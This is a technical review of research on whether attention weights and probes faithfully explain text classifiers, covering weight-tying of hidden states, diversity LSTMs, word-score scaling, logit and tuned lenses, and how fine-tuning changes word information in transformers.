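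Suppose every hidden state encodes its own word perfectly but also carries the previous word's evidence for the label. In "superb film", the logits at the two positions would be 0 and 4. If "film" has 90% of the attention, the weighted total is 3.6, and swapping the weights reduces it to 0.4. This network has the highest possible mutual information, its output changes sharply when the attention weights are shuffled, and it keeps uninformative positions near 0.5. It would do very well on all three of the paper's measures, even though its attention map would be off by one word throughout.

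The size of the drop also depends on things unrelated to explanation, and it can change greatly with a small shift in the logits of neutral words. On the anaemia notes with dot-product attention, equal weights reduced the tied model's F1 from 91.0 to zero, which means the model found none of the positive cases. Imagine a positive note of 1,920 words in which 1,900 neutral words each have a logit of −0.1 and 20 informative words each have a logit of 6. Equal weights give an average of (−190 + 120)/1,920 ≈ −0.04, so the model calls the note negative. If this happens to every positive note, F1 is zero. If the neutral words' logits had been slightly positive instead, the model might have called every note positive, and its F1 would have been 67 on a test set with equal classes.

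Per-position probability has a similar weakness. It falls when neutral words move to the decision boundary, which is what Tutek and Šnajder want, but it also falls when a model becomes less confident everywhere. They describe one sentence as a rare example in which the modified models were more confident in the correct answer than the base model, which implies that the modified models were usually less confident. It would be fairer to compare each position's probability with the model's confidence in the text as a whole.

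None of the three measures checks whether the heavily weighted words are the right ones. The paper defines faithfulness using human judgements of relevance, but the experiments don't test this definition because most of the datasets don't include such judgements. Tutek and Šnajder acknowledge this, call for datasets that include them, and say that their methods are by no means foolproof.

Tutek and Šnajder also repeated Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiment, in which a second network learns to copy a model's predictions with different attention weights. When the original model was trained with masked language modelling, the copy lost more accuracy in matching its predictions for the same change in attention weights. Tutek and Šnajder draw few conclusions from this, because a copy that has to repeat the original's exact mistakes will probably rely on similar patterns. Also, without knowing which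 explanations are plausible, nobody can say whether very different weights are wrong or just an alternative.

### Deeper LSTMs

Preliminary experiments with two and three LSTM layers reused the settings that worked best with one layer. The table shows the drop in F1, in points, from shuffling the attention weights.

| Texts | Layers | Base | Tying | Masked language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
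| Treebank | 1 | 5.0 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| | 2 | 1.2 | 14.5 | 5.9 |
| | 3 | 0.7 | 13.9 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| | 2 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| | 3 | 0.1 | 12.8 | 62.5 |
| Baseball or hockey | 1 | 14.1 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| | 2 | 5.6 | 25.5 | 35.0 |
| | 3 | 0.0 | 39.3 | 17.4 |
| IMDB | 1 | 13.4 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
| | 2 | 3.8 | 41.1 | 21.7 |
| | 3 | 1.4 | 21.3 | 84.5 |

Without a word-level objective, adding layers makes the attention weights almost irrelevant. In the three-layer base model for newsgroup posts, shuffling the weights changed nothing. This makes sense if each layer lets more evidence spread between positions.

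Tying still had a clear effect in every deeper network, but in all but one case the effect was smaller than with a single layer. Masked language modelling had erratic effects. The three-layer model's F1 on IMDB fell by 84.5 points when the weights were shuffled and from 87.1 to zero when they were equal, which again suggests a bias in the neutral words more than a sudden gain in readability. Tutek and Šnajder call the results far from conclusive.

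### The larger study of 2022

*Toward Practical Usage of the Attention Mechanism as a Tool for Interpretability* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) extended the work to a wide range of recurrent networks. The accompanying chapter of the thesis covers LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks with one to three layers, on the same datasets except the diabetes notes. It also adds two versions of tying. One penalises absolute differences instead of squared ones, and the other, called elastic tying, combines the two penalties.

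Unlike the first paper, the chapter separates lateral leakage from "vertical information blockage", in which the gates erase a word's input on its way up to the hidden state. Leakage corresponds to the added context described in the previous section, and blockage to the lost identity. Tutek measures blockage by mutual information and leakage by how much damage changing the attention weights causes.

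F1 changes only when a predicted label changes, so the study also uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (1 or 0). If shuffling lowers a positive review's probability from 0.95 to 0.60, the review is still classified as positive and F1 doesn't change, but the review's contribution to the Brier score rises from 0.0025 to 0.16.

Averaged over datasets and models, tying lowered the F1 score under changed attention weights by a further 0.14 and raised the Brier score by 0.07. Both numbers measure fragility, which is limited evidence of faithfulness. The drops were smallest on the Treebank and AG News, which have the shortest texts. Tutek points out that when attention is spread equally, each informative word gets more weight in a short text than in a long one. Tying also raised mutual information consistently, with little variation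 between runs, whereas masked language modelling gave inconsistent improvements that varied a lot.

To assess plausibility, the study measured how much attention went to words in a sentiment lexicon of about 6,800 positive and negative words. According to the 2022 article, tying increased attention to these words by 53.6% on average. The shares below are calculated from the totals in the thesis, which are averaged over five runs and all network types and depths.

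| Variant | Treebank | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 25% | 26% |
| Concatenation | 34% | 38% |
| Tying, squared differences | 38% | 46% |
| Tying, absolute differences | 38% | 45% |
| Elastic tying | 38% | 45% |
| Masked language modelling | 32% | 46% |

Concatenation complicates the account of leakage. LSTMs and GRUs remained about as insensitive to attention changes as before, so evidence was apparently still spreading between positions. Yet much more attention went to sentiment words. A likely reason is that the attention layer scores each position from its hidden state, and it can easily recognise "superb" when that state includes a copy of the embedding. Retaining the word thus seems to help attention find the words that people consider relevant, even if it doesn't make the decision depend on them. That would make the explanation more plausible without an equal gain in faithfulness,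 which is especially undesirable when the decision is high-stakes.

The lexicon is a rough substitute for human judgement. It counts "good" as positive even after "not", it lacks many words that matter only in film reviews, and it does not apply to the news articles or medical notes. Tutek accepts that some words outside it are not really neutral.

### Do other explanation methods agree more?

If leakage also makes it harder to trace a decision back to the inputs that mattered, tying hidden states to their inputs should help methods that do this. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) tested this in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, using an LSTM with attention and DistilBERT, a small pre-trained transformer. They compared four methods for scoring input words: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which traces differences from a neutral reference input back through the network), and a variant of each based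 on Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among contributors.

Earlier studies measured agreement with rank correlation, which Jukić and colleagues consider too sensitive to unimportant words. In their made-up example, two methods both give "great" by far the highest score in a sentence but rank the other six words in opposite order. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, is −0.43, while Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves, is 0.99.

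The table shows the average Pearson correlation between pairs of methods. SUBJ is a set of film snippets labelled as subjective or objective, and TREC contains questions about people or other entities. The next part of this section explains "diversity", a penalty on hidden states that point in similar directions.

| Texts | LSTM, base | LSTM, tying | LSTM, diversity | DistilBERT, base | DistilBERT, tying | DistilBERT, diversity |
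|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Treebank | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| TREC | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| IMDB | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Tying hidden states to their inputs increased agreement between methods in all eight cases. It lowered test F1 by at most 0.03, partly because Jukić and colleagues chose the strongest penalty that kept validation F1 within 0.03 of the base model's. They conclude that the entanglement of different words' information in the hidden states probably causes both unfaithful attention and disagreement between methods.

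If a network's output were a linear function of its inputs, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT would give identical scores for the same reference input. A penalty that pulls hidden states towards fixed embeddings makes the LSTM's part of the computation more nearly linear, so the two methods could agree more because the function is simpler, whether or not their earlier scores were wrong. That agreement would still be useful to someone who wants explanations, but it wouldn't show that the earlier explanations failed because of missing word information.

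For the LSTM, the averages also slightly overstate the agreement. DeepLIFT and its Shapley variant gave the same scores on every dataset, so one of the six pairs always had an agreement of 1. Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is evidence of faithfulness only if most of the methods are close to the truth, which they can't verify.

They were also surprised to find that methods agreed least on texts that were easy for the base model. Average agreement was between 0.24 and 0.34 on easy texts and between 0.36 and 0.50 on ambiguous ones. They suggest that easy texts contain so much supporting evidence that small changes to the input hardly affect the output, which leaves gradient-based methods little to measure. This pattern fits the earlier suspicion that leakage accompanies confident predictions.

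### Pushing hidden states apart

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* attacks the same problem without asking any state to resemble its word. It starts from the observation that an LSTM's hidden states within a text point in similar directions, so that almost any weighted average of them comes out much the same. The paper measures this by *conicity*, the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean of them all:

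conicity(H) = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(hᵢ, h̄)

Conicity is 1 when all the hidden states point in the same direction. If n states have equal lengths and are all at right angles to one another, it is 1/√n, or 0.24 for a 17-word sentence. On the Treebank, random directions gave a conicity of 0.25, while the LSTM's states gave 0.68.

One remedy, the *diversity LSTM*, adds λ × conicity(H) to the loss, with λ at 0.5 for most datasets. The other, the *orthogonal LSTM*, changes the network itself. At each step it takes the proposed state ĥₜ and subtracts the part that points along the sum m of the earlier states:

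hₜ = ĥₜ − [(ĥₜ·m)/(m·m)] m

Suppose the state for "superb" is (2, 0) and the LSTM's proposed state for "film" is (2, 1). The subtraction removes (2, 0), the evidence inherited from "superb", and leaves (0, 1). But if the second word were "brilliant" and the proposed state were (4, 1), the subtraction would remove (4, 0) and also leave (0, 1). It removes new evidence along with inherited evidence when both lie in the same direction, so the network has to learn to represent a second positive word differently.

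The table compares accuracy, in percent, with conicity in brackets, and includes a model without context.

| Texts | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM | No context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treebank | 81.79 (0.68) | 79.95 (0.20) | 80.05 (0.28) | 80.05 |
| IMDB | 89.49 (0.69) | 88.54 (0.08) | 88.71 (0.18) | 88.29 |
| Yelp | 95.60 (0.53) | 95.40 (0.06) | 96.00 (0.18) | 92.85 |
| Anaemia | 88.54 (0.46) | 90.09 (0.09) | 90.17 (0.12) | 88.27 |
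| Questions about CNN articles | 63.07 (0.45) | 58.19 (0.06) | 54.30 (0.07) | 37.40 |

On the Treebank and IMDB, the modified LSTMs did little or no better than a model that ignores context, so anyone who wants readable attention on such tasks could leave out the recurrent layer. Yelp and the CNN questions provide better evidence for the modifications, because context helps there and the modified networks kept most of that benefit.

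With either change, shuffling the attention weights altered the output much more, and removing fewer highly attended states was enough to flip the label. The diversity LSTM also moved attention away from punctuation. On Yelp, where punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens, its share of attention fell from 28.6% to 3.1%.

To test whether attention fell on words the model needed, the paper trained a separate system to pick a short set of words, a *rationale*, from which the classifier could still predict the label. On the Treebank, the ordinary LSTM put 34.8% of its attention on rationales containing 24.0% of the words, while the diversity LSTM put 62.4% on rationales containing 17.5%. The average relative increase in the share of attention on rationales was about 54% across eight classification datasets. On Amazon reviews, though, the share rose only from 34.6% to 39.6% while the rationales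 grew from 16.2% to 24.0% of the words, so attention became less concentrated on rationales relative to their length.

The correlation between attention weights and gradient scores rose on most datasets, for example from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI sentence pairs. When 15 computer science graduates compared attention maps, they preferred the diversity LSTM's for 72.3% of Yelp reviews. They judged which map better explained the prediction, so the test measures plausibility.

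Conicity does not measure retention or leakage. Two states at (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a conicity of 0.995, but a decoder can tell them apart by the second number. If the output weights are (0, 1), the two positions support opposite labels, and shuffling their attention weights strongly affects the output. A network could also lower its conicity by giving every *position* its own direction, regardless of the word there. The diversity LSTM's results therefore suggest that attention can become more informative without an explicit requirement to retain words, but establishing whether its states do retain them would require measuring how well the words can be identified from the states.

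### Adding a score for the word itself

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, took from Tutek and Šnajder the point that an attention weight applies to a word in context. Instead of changing the hidden states, they gave each word in the vocabulary a score that doesn't depend on context, and multiplied it into the weighted sum:

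s = Σₜ αₜ s(xₜ) hₜ

Here s(xₜ) is the score of the word xₜ. In the simplest version, the model learns one number u for each word and computes s(xₜ) as u times the sum of the numbers in the word's embedding. A second version learns a separate weight for each number in the embedding, and a third passes the scaled embedding through a small convolutional filter. The paper calls these methods task-scaling, or TaSc.

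Chrysostomou and Aletras tested it on five datasets with five kinds of encoder. They ranked the input words by the attention weight α, by the gradient of the prediction with respect to α, and by the product of the two. For each ranking, they removed the top-ranked word and recorded how often the predicted label changed. A better ranking should produce more changes. The figures below are for additive attention.

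| Ranking | Without word scores | With the three kinds of word score |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4% | 7.3%, 6.5%, 5.4% |
| Gradient | 8.2% | 10.2%, 11.2%, 10.4% |
| Attention × gradient | 11.7% | 14.0%, 13.5%, 12.2% |

The change made results worse for the attention weights alone, and the same happened with dot-product attention. This is less surprising given that a position's influence now depends on αₜ × s(xₜ), the attention weight times the word score. A word with a weight of 0.5 and a score of 0.1 therefore counts for less than one with a weight of 0.2 and a score of 2. An ordinary attention map leaves out the score, but the gradient with respect to αₜ includes it, which probably explains why the gradient-based rankings improved.

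In a second test, they removed words in order of rank until the label changed. With the product ranking, this took 17% of the words when the model had the simplest word scores and 32% when it had none. The plain attention ranking improved less, from 44% to 39%. On anaemia notes, which averaged 2,180 words, the number of words to remove fell from 220 to 44. Word omission and other gradient methods also needed fewer removals in most cases when the model had word scores, so adding the scores seems to have made the classifier itself easier to explain, not only its attention weights.

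F1 scores stayed comparable overall, but the explanation is no longer the simple set of attention weights over words that people had wanted to read. It also relies on deleting words, which carries the usual risk that the classifier reacts to the unnatural text. And because the hidden states still mix context, a word score can reduce the influence of "film" but can't remove the evidence from "superb" that is mixed into the hidden state for "film".

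## Pre-trained transformers used as classifiers

Tutek and Šnajder's argument concerns networks that learn to classify from labels. Many people now classify texts with a transformer pre-trained to predict words in a huge collection of text. They can put the text and a question in a prompt and take the model's answer as the label, or they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so it can't teach the model to discard anything. Fine-tuning can use the same label loss as before, but it starts from weights that already produce states containing a lot of information about words.

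### A yes-or-no question about a picture

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured what a prompted model retains besides its answer. They showed pictures to three vision-language models (which take both images and text) and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word." Some pictures were computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects, and the rest were ordinary photographs. They then tested whether linear probes could predict details of the picture from the model's state as it produces its answer.

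The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on the computer-generated scenes. The figures for colour and size are accuracies for the object in the question, averaged over the possible values. The last column is the average error in counting the other objects.

| What the probe received | Colour | Size | Error in count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Provisional "yes" and "no" logits from every layer | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
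| Top 2 final logits | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| About as many final logits as the model has layers | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
| 15 times as many | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| *Baseline* | *0.12* | *0.50* | *2.00* |

The top two logits belong to "yes" and "no", and a probe given only these two predicts colour with near-chance accuracy. With 30 to 40 logits, the probe recovers colour nearly as well as it does from the best hidden layer. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state, so the probe can use at most as many directions of that state as it has logits. In the other two models, accuracy for colour was also near chance with two logits and much higher with more.

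The question often names the object's colour, which makes colour an imperfect test of *unasked* details. In 72.8% of the descriptions, the object had one adjective, as in "yellow sphere". Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separated the attributes that the question mentioned from those it didn't. Probes recovered both well from a moderate number of logits, but did better on the mentioned ones. In a stricter test on the photographs, the probe had to tell whether a person was present when the question was about something else. Its accuracy was 0.94 from the best hidden layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.50 (chance) from the top two logits, and 0.92 from 13 times as many logits as layers.

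The model thus carries many details that its answer doesn't need. But the probed state is at the end of the prompt, and the details in it come from the picture, so they are context added to the token at that position. They give no reason to think that the state at "sphere" mainly represents "sphere".

### Why the details survive

A transformer's residual connections are one reason to expect it to retain input information. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, and researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. If the vector is (3, 1) and a layer adds (0, 2), the result is (3, 3), and the first number is unchanged. To erase that number, a layer would have to add −3 to it. An ordinary LSTM layer does not keep its input by default, because it computes a new hidden state at each position. Residual connections make erasure less likely but not impossible, and they do not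 stop information from spreading between positions.

Fedzechkina and colleagues also point out that the information bottleneck defines a good representation relative to one target, while a general-purpose model has to serve many targets that nobody has specified in advance. A user might next ask about size in the same picture, or ask for a caption. A model that kept only the information needed to answer one yes-or-no question would do badly on these other tasks.

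This second reason explains why the model extracts so many details from the picture. It is a weaker explanation of why those details reach the answer position, because later tokens could in principle attend to the picture directly. The experiment can't separate the two reasons, since all three models had both residual connections and general pre-training.

### What fine-tuning on labels changes

*Leveraging Conditional Mutual Information to Improve Large Language Model Fine-Tuning For Classification* (2025) describes the usual way to turn a language model into a classifier. A new output layer with weights W receives the last-layer state hₛ of one position, either a special token or the last token of the text, and computes

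P(label | text) = softmax(hₛW)

Training then adjusts W and the rest of the model to minimise

label loss + γ × pre-training loss

The loss includes word prediction only if γ is above zero. If γ is zero, the loss depends only on how well the model predicts the label, so the last-layer state at "film" has no effect on it unless "film" is the position chosen to feed the output layer. In lower layers, the state at "film" affects the loss only through what later layers pass on to the chosen position.

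The early evidence on how this affects the other states came from BERT, a masked language model. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the 12-layer version on three tasks. One was a classification task, MNLI, which consists of sentence pairs for natural language inference. They trained probes to predict linguistic properties of words and phrases before and after fine-tuning. The F1 scores below include two controls, one with only the input embeddings and one with random weights.

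| Property | Before | After MNLI | Embeddings only | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | 97.4 | 88.5 | 83.9 |
| Type of phrase | 84.4 | 82.2 | 60.2 | 71.5 |
| Type of named entity | 96.2 | 95.9 | 89.6 | 86.2 |
| Relation between two entities | 79.5 | 78.8 | 58.8 | 39.0 |

Most of the differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. If fine-tuning had made the words unreadable, the part-of-speech score would probably have dropped more. But a probe can label both "film" and "movie" as nouns without telling them apart, so these scores don't show whether each state still identifies its word.

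Merchant and colleagues also compared how the states were arranged before and after fine-tuning. For 5,000 tokens, they calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of states in each model, then correlated the two sets of similarities. Rotating the whole layer wouldn't affect this measure. In the second-to-last layer, the correlation on Wikipedia sentences was still 0.84 after fine-tuning on MNLI, and most of the change was in the top layers. The states changed considerably more on MNLI's own sentences, which are the kind of text the classifier is for.

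Fine-tuning appears to change how a model encodes information more than it removes information. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) tested this by applying probes trained on the original BERT to the fine-tuned states and by training new probes. The top layers appeared strongly affected, especially when measured with the old probes. Yet fine-tuning on paraphrase labels slightly improved predictions of the words' semantic classes. Fine-tuning on part-of-speech tags, a word-level task, worsened them more noticeably, perhaps because syntactic information took up capacity in the upper layers.

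Evidence for the label also spreads to every position. *PoWER-BERT* (2020) examined a BERT classifier for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which normally makes its prediction from the special token at the start. Using the last-layer vector from a different position lowered the accuracy of 92.43% by only 1.2% on average. Similarly, most positions in Tutek and Šnajder's LSTMs could produce the label for the whole sentence. *PoWER-BERT* also found that the vectors within a sentence became steadily more alike from layer to layer. *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?* (2021) suggests that when a few words are enough to determine the label, they come to dominate the others. It found that adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the model on deliberately difficult variations of its inputs, reduces this dominance and keeps the word vectors more diverse.

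More recent work doesn't agree on how much the top layers lose. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) analysed BERT with sparse autoencoders, which describe each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It concluded that the model begins adapting to its task around the sixth layer and that the twelfth largely discards general linguistic features. This need not conflict with the results of Merchant and colleagues, because a newly trained probe can still recover a property after the corresponding feature has dropped out of the autoencoder's description. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) tracked how small word replacements affected each layer of a fine-tuned BERT and likewise described the final layer as behaving like a task-specific classifier.

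Studies of larger models have mostly tracked information about the label. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of four language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on tasks that included sentiment classification. They predicted the label from each layer's representations, and accuracy rose mostly in the later layers.

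Testing Tutek and Šnajder's claim directly would require training a probe on each layer to predict the word at each position, before and after fine-tuning on labels. None of these studies did this. The indirect evidence suggests that the lower layers retain information about word identity about as well as before fine-tuning, but it is less certain that the top layers do.

### Probes for the word itself

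Word-identity probes on models without this kind of fine-tuning give a baseline for what fine-tuning could change. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two models trained to represent whole texts as vectors. A linear probe identified the input token easily in the first layers and least accurately around the middle. Its accuracy partly recovered in later layers, then fell again near the end. A low score in the middle or final layers of a fine-tuned classifier would therefore not be enough to show that training on the labels caused it.

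The models trained to represent whole texts are the closest to classifiers, because their final training optimised a vector for the text rather than predictions of words. Rizwan and colleagues tested whether a sentence's vector was closer to that of a paraphrase than to that of a similarly worded sentence with a different meaning. The models did almost perfectly when the meanings differed in a named entity, but often failed when only an attribute or a relation had changed, such as a colour or who did what to whom. Wording therefore still strongly influenced the vectors after this training.

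*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models for a word's *lexeme*, the dictionary entry shared by "walk" and "walked". In English, a linear probe's accuracy was 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers and fell with depth, most steeply in BERT and similar models. In the middle layers, accuracy was about 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream but only 0.2 to 0.4 on the outputs of the attention heads. This fits the idea that residual connections preserve the word while attention brings in context. Lexeme accuracy also declined during pre-training, in line with the compression Conklin and colleagues observed.

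Li and Subramani checked whether the probes had merely memorised their training data by giving each word form a random class and training identical probes to predict it. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. Selectivity was close to zero for lexemes, and they concluded that surface correlations explained most of the high early accuracy. This is a fair objection to the claim that the models group "walk" with "walked", but not to the claim that a state identifies its word, because a probe can predict the random class only by recognising the word form.

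### When a token gives way to a word

A hidden state can lose information about its own token because it has come to represent something more useful. Language models split less common words into pieces. Llama-2-7b, for example, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means "north" or "east", so the model has to assemble the word's meaning somewhere in its hidden states.

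*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each probe used a single hidden state to predict the current token, one of the three before it, or the next one. For most tokens, accuracy on the current and earlier tokens declined gradually through the layers, but at the last token of a multi-token word or name, it dropped sharply in the early layers. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes could no longer recover either "Star" or "Wars" from the hidden state at "Wars" after the early layers.

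Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama-2-7b overwrites information about an expression's individual tokens while forming a representation of the whole. They argue that a shortage of names in the probes' training data does not explain the probes' failure. Accuracy showed no comparable drop on the first and middle tokens of names, and sequences with and without erasure were about equally common in the training data.

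They then used erasure to search for such expressions, scoring each sequence by how much the probes' confidence in the correct tokens fell between layers 1 and 9. Although erasure is a real pattern on average, it detected individual words poorly. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names, but it found fewer than 2% of all the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, although some of the rest were set phrases such as "gold medalists".

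*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models assemble words. When models read text split into single characters, their hidden states came to match the embeddings of whole-word tokens that were not in the input.

These models learned to predict text, so training on labels alone can't be the cause of this erasure. The erasure also needn't harm an explanation. If the state at "astern" represents "northeastern", a weight on that state is misleading when attached to the fragment but reasonable when attached to the whole word. "Erasure" here means that a linear probe fails, which is compatible with the theorem that the state still determines the whole prompt so far.

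### Lenses and coordinates

Researchers who study pre-trained transformers rarely expect a hidden state to resemble its input, so they translate it into a readable form. Each translation method makes different assumptions.

The *logit lens*, which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, produces provisional word predictions by applying the model's final output layer directly to an earlier state, skipping the remaining layers. This works only if the earlier layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the method unreliable for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

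The *tuned lens* that the paper proposes first passes the state hₗ from layer l through a learned matrix Aₗ and adds a learned vector bₗ:

logits = output layer(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Training adjusts Aₗ and bₗ to make these predictions match the model's final ones as closely as possible. Suppose an early layer's predictions are rotated by 90° relative to the output layer's coordinates, as in the earlier example with "film" and "movie". The logit lens then decodes "film" as "movie", but a tuned lens can learn to undo the rotation.

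| Method | What researchers train | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | The layer already uses the output layer's coordinates |
| Tuned lens | One matrix and one vector per layer | A linear map and a shift lead to those coordinates |
| Probe | A new classifier for each property | The property is in a form that the chosen kind of classifier can read |

Both lenses show which word the model is about to predict. In a next-word model, a lens applied at "film" lists candidates for the *following* word, so "film" can be missing from the list even if the state still encodes it. To look for the input word, *Word Recovery* compares states with the table of input embeddings, which assumes that the states have stayed in or returned to the input's coordinates. Rizwan and colleagues relax that assumption by learning a linear map and a shift for each layer before the comparison.

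Fine-tuning on labels makes the lenses harder to apply. A classifier's new output layer produces labels. The old layer can be put back, but the label loss does not keep the states aligned with it. *CLSGen* (2026) reports that the quality of a language model's text declined during classification-only fine-tuning. The states may have lost information about words, or the output layer may no longer have matched the states' coordinates. A newly trained probe could help distinguish these explanations.

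Li and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how much information each layer contained about the label. Scores were higher after fine-tuning, which they interpret as the layers containing more task information. But the scores would also rise if fine-tuning moved the same information into the output layer's coordinates.

### Readable but unused

A probe can read information that a classifier ignores. For example, a probe could read the words from the encoder described earlier, which kept a copy of them but gave that copy an output weight of zero.

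In the Apple experiment, too, the size of the object could be read from the hidden states with an accuracy of 0.89, but with an accuracy of only 0.56 from the two logits that decide between "yes" and "no". Fedzechkina and colleagues state that probes measure whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. Merchant and colleagues suggest that this distinction explains why fine-tuned versions of BERT retained grammatical information even though earlier tests had found such models relying on shortcuts, such as words shared between two sentences.

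To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. Li and colleagues replaced the words that carried the sentiment of a text with a mask, then estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the decision. The score of a connection into component v is

|average of (gradient of the output with respect to v's input) · (change in that input)|

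The output here is the gap between the logit of the correct label and the highest logit among the other labels. Because a gradient only approximates the effect of a change, they also swapped in the actual activations from the masked text. Doing this for the top-scoring connections damaged performance much more than for the same number of random ones.

The layers with the most important components were mostly not the ones that fine-tuning changed most. So a large change in a layer's representations is a poor guide to where the model makes its decision, just as a successful probe is a poor guide to what information the model relies on.

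Some interventions also don't test whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. Li and Subramani added vectors to hidden states to change word forms, such as a past tense into an "-ing" form. In models whose middle layers compress the states into few dimensions, this worked less well in those layers, even though probes there remained accurate. But they judged success by whether their own probe's prediction changed, so the test doesn't show whether the model's output would have changed. The tuned lens has somewhat better support in this respect, because the features that most influenced its readings also strongly influenced the model itself.

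A model may still use information that a probe fails to decode, because a later layer may be able to decode it, as in the earlier example of a word coded as the product of two numbers.
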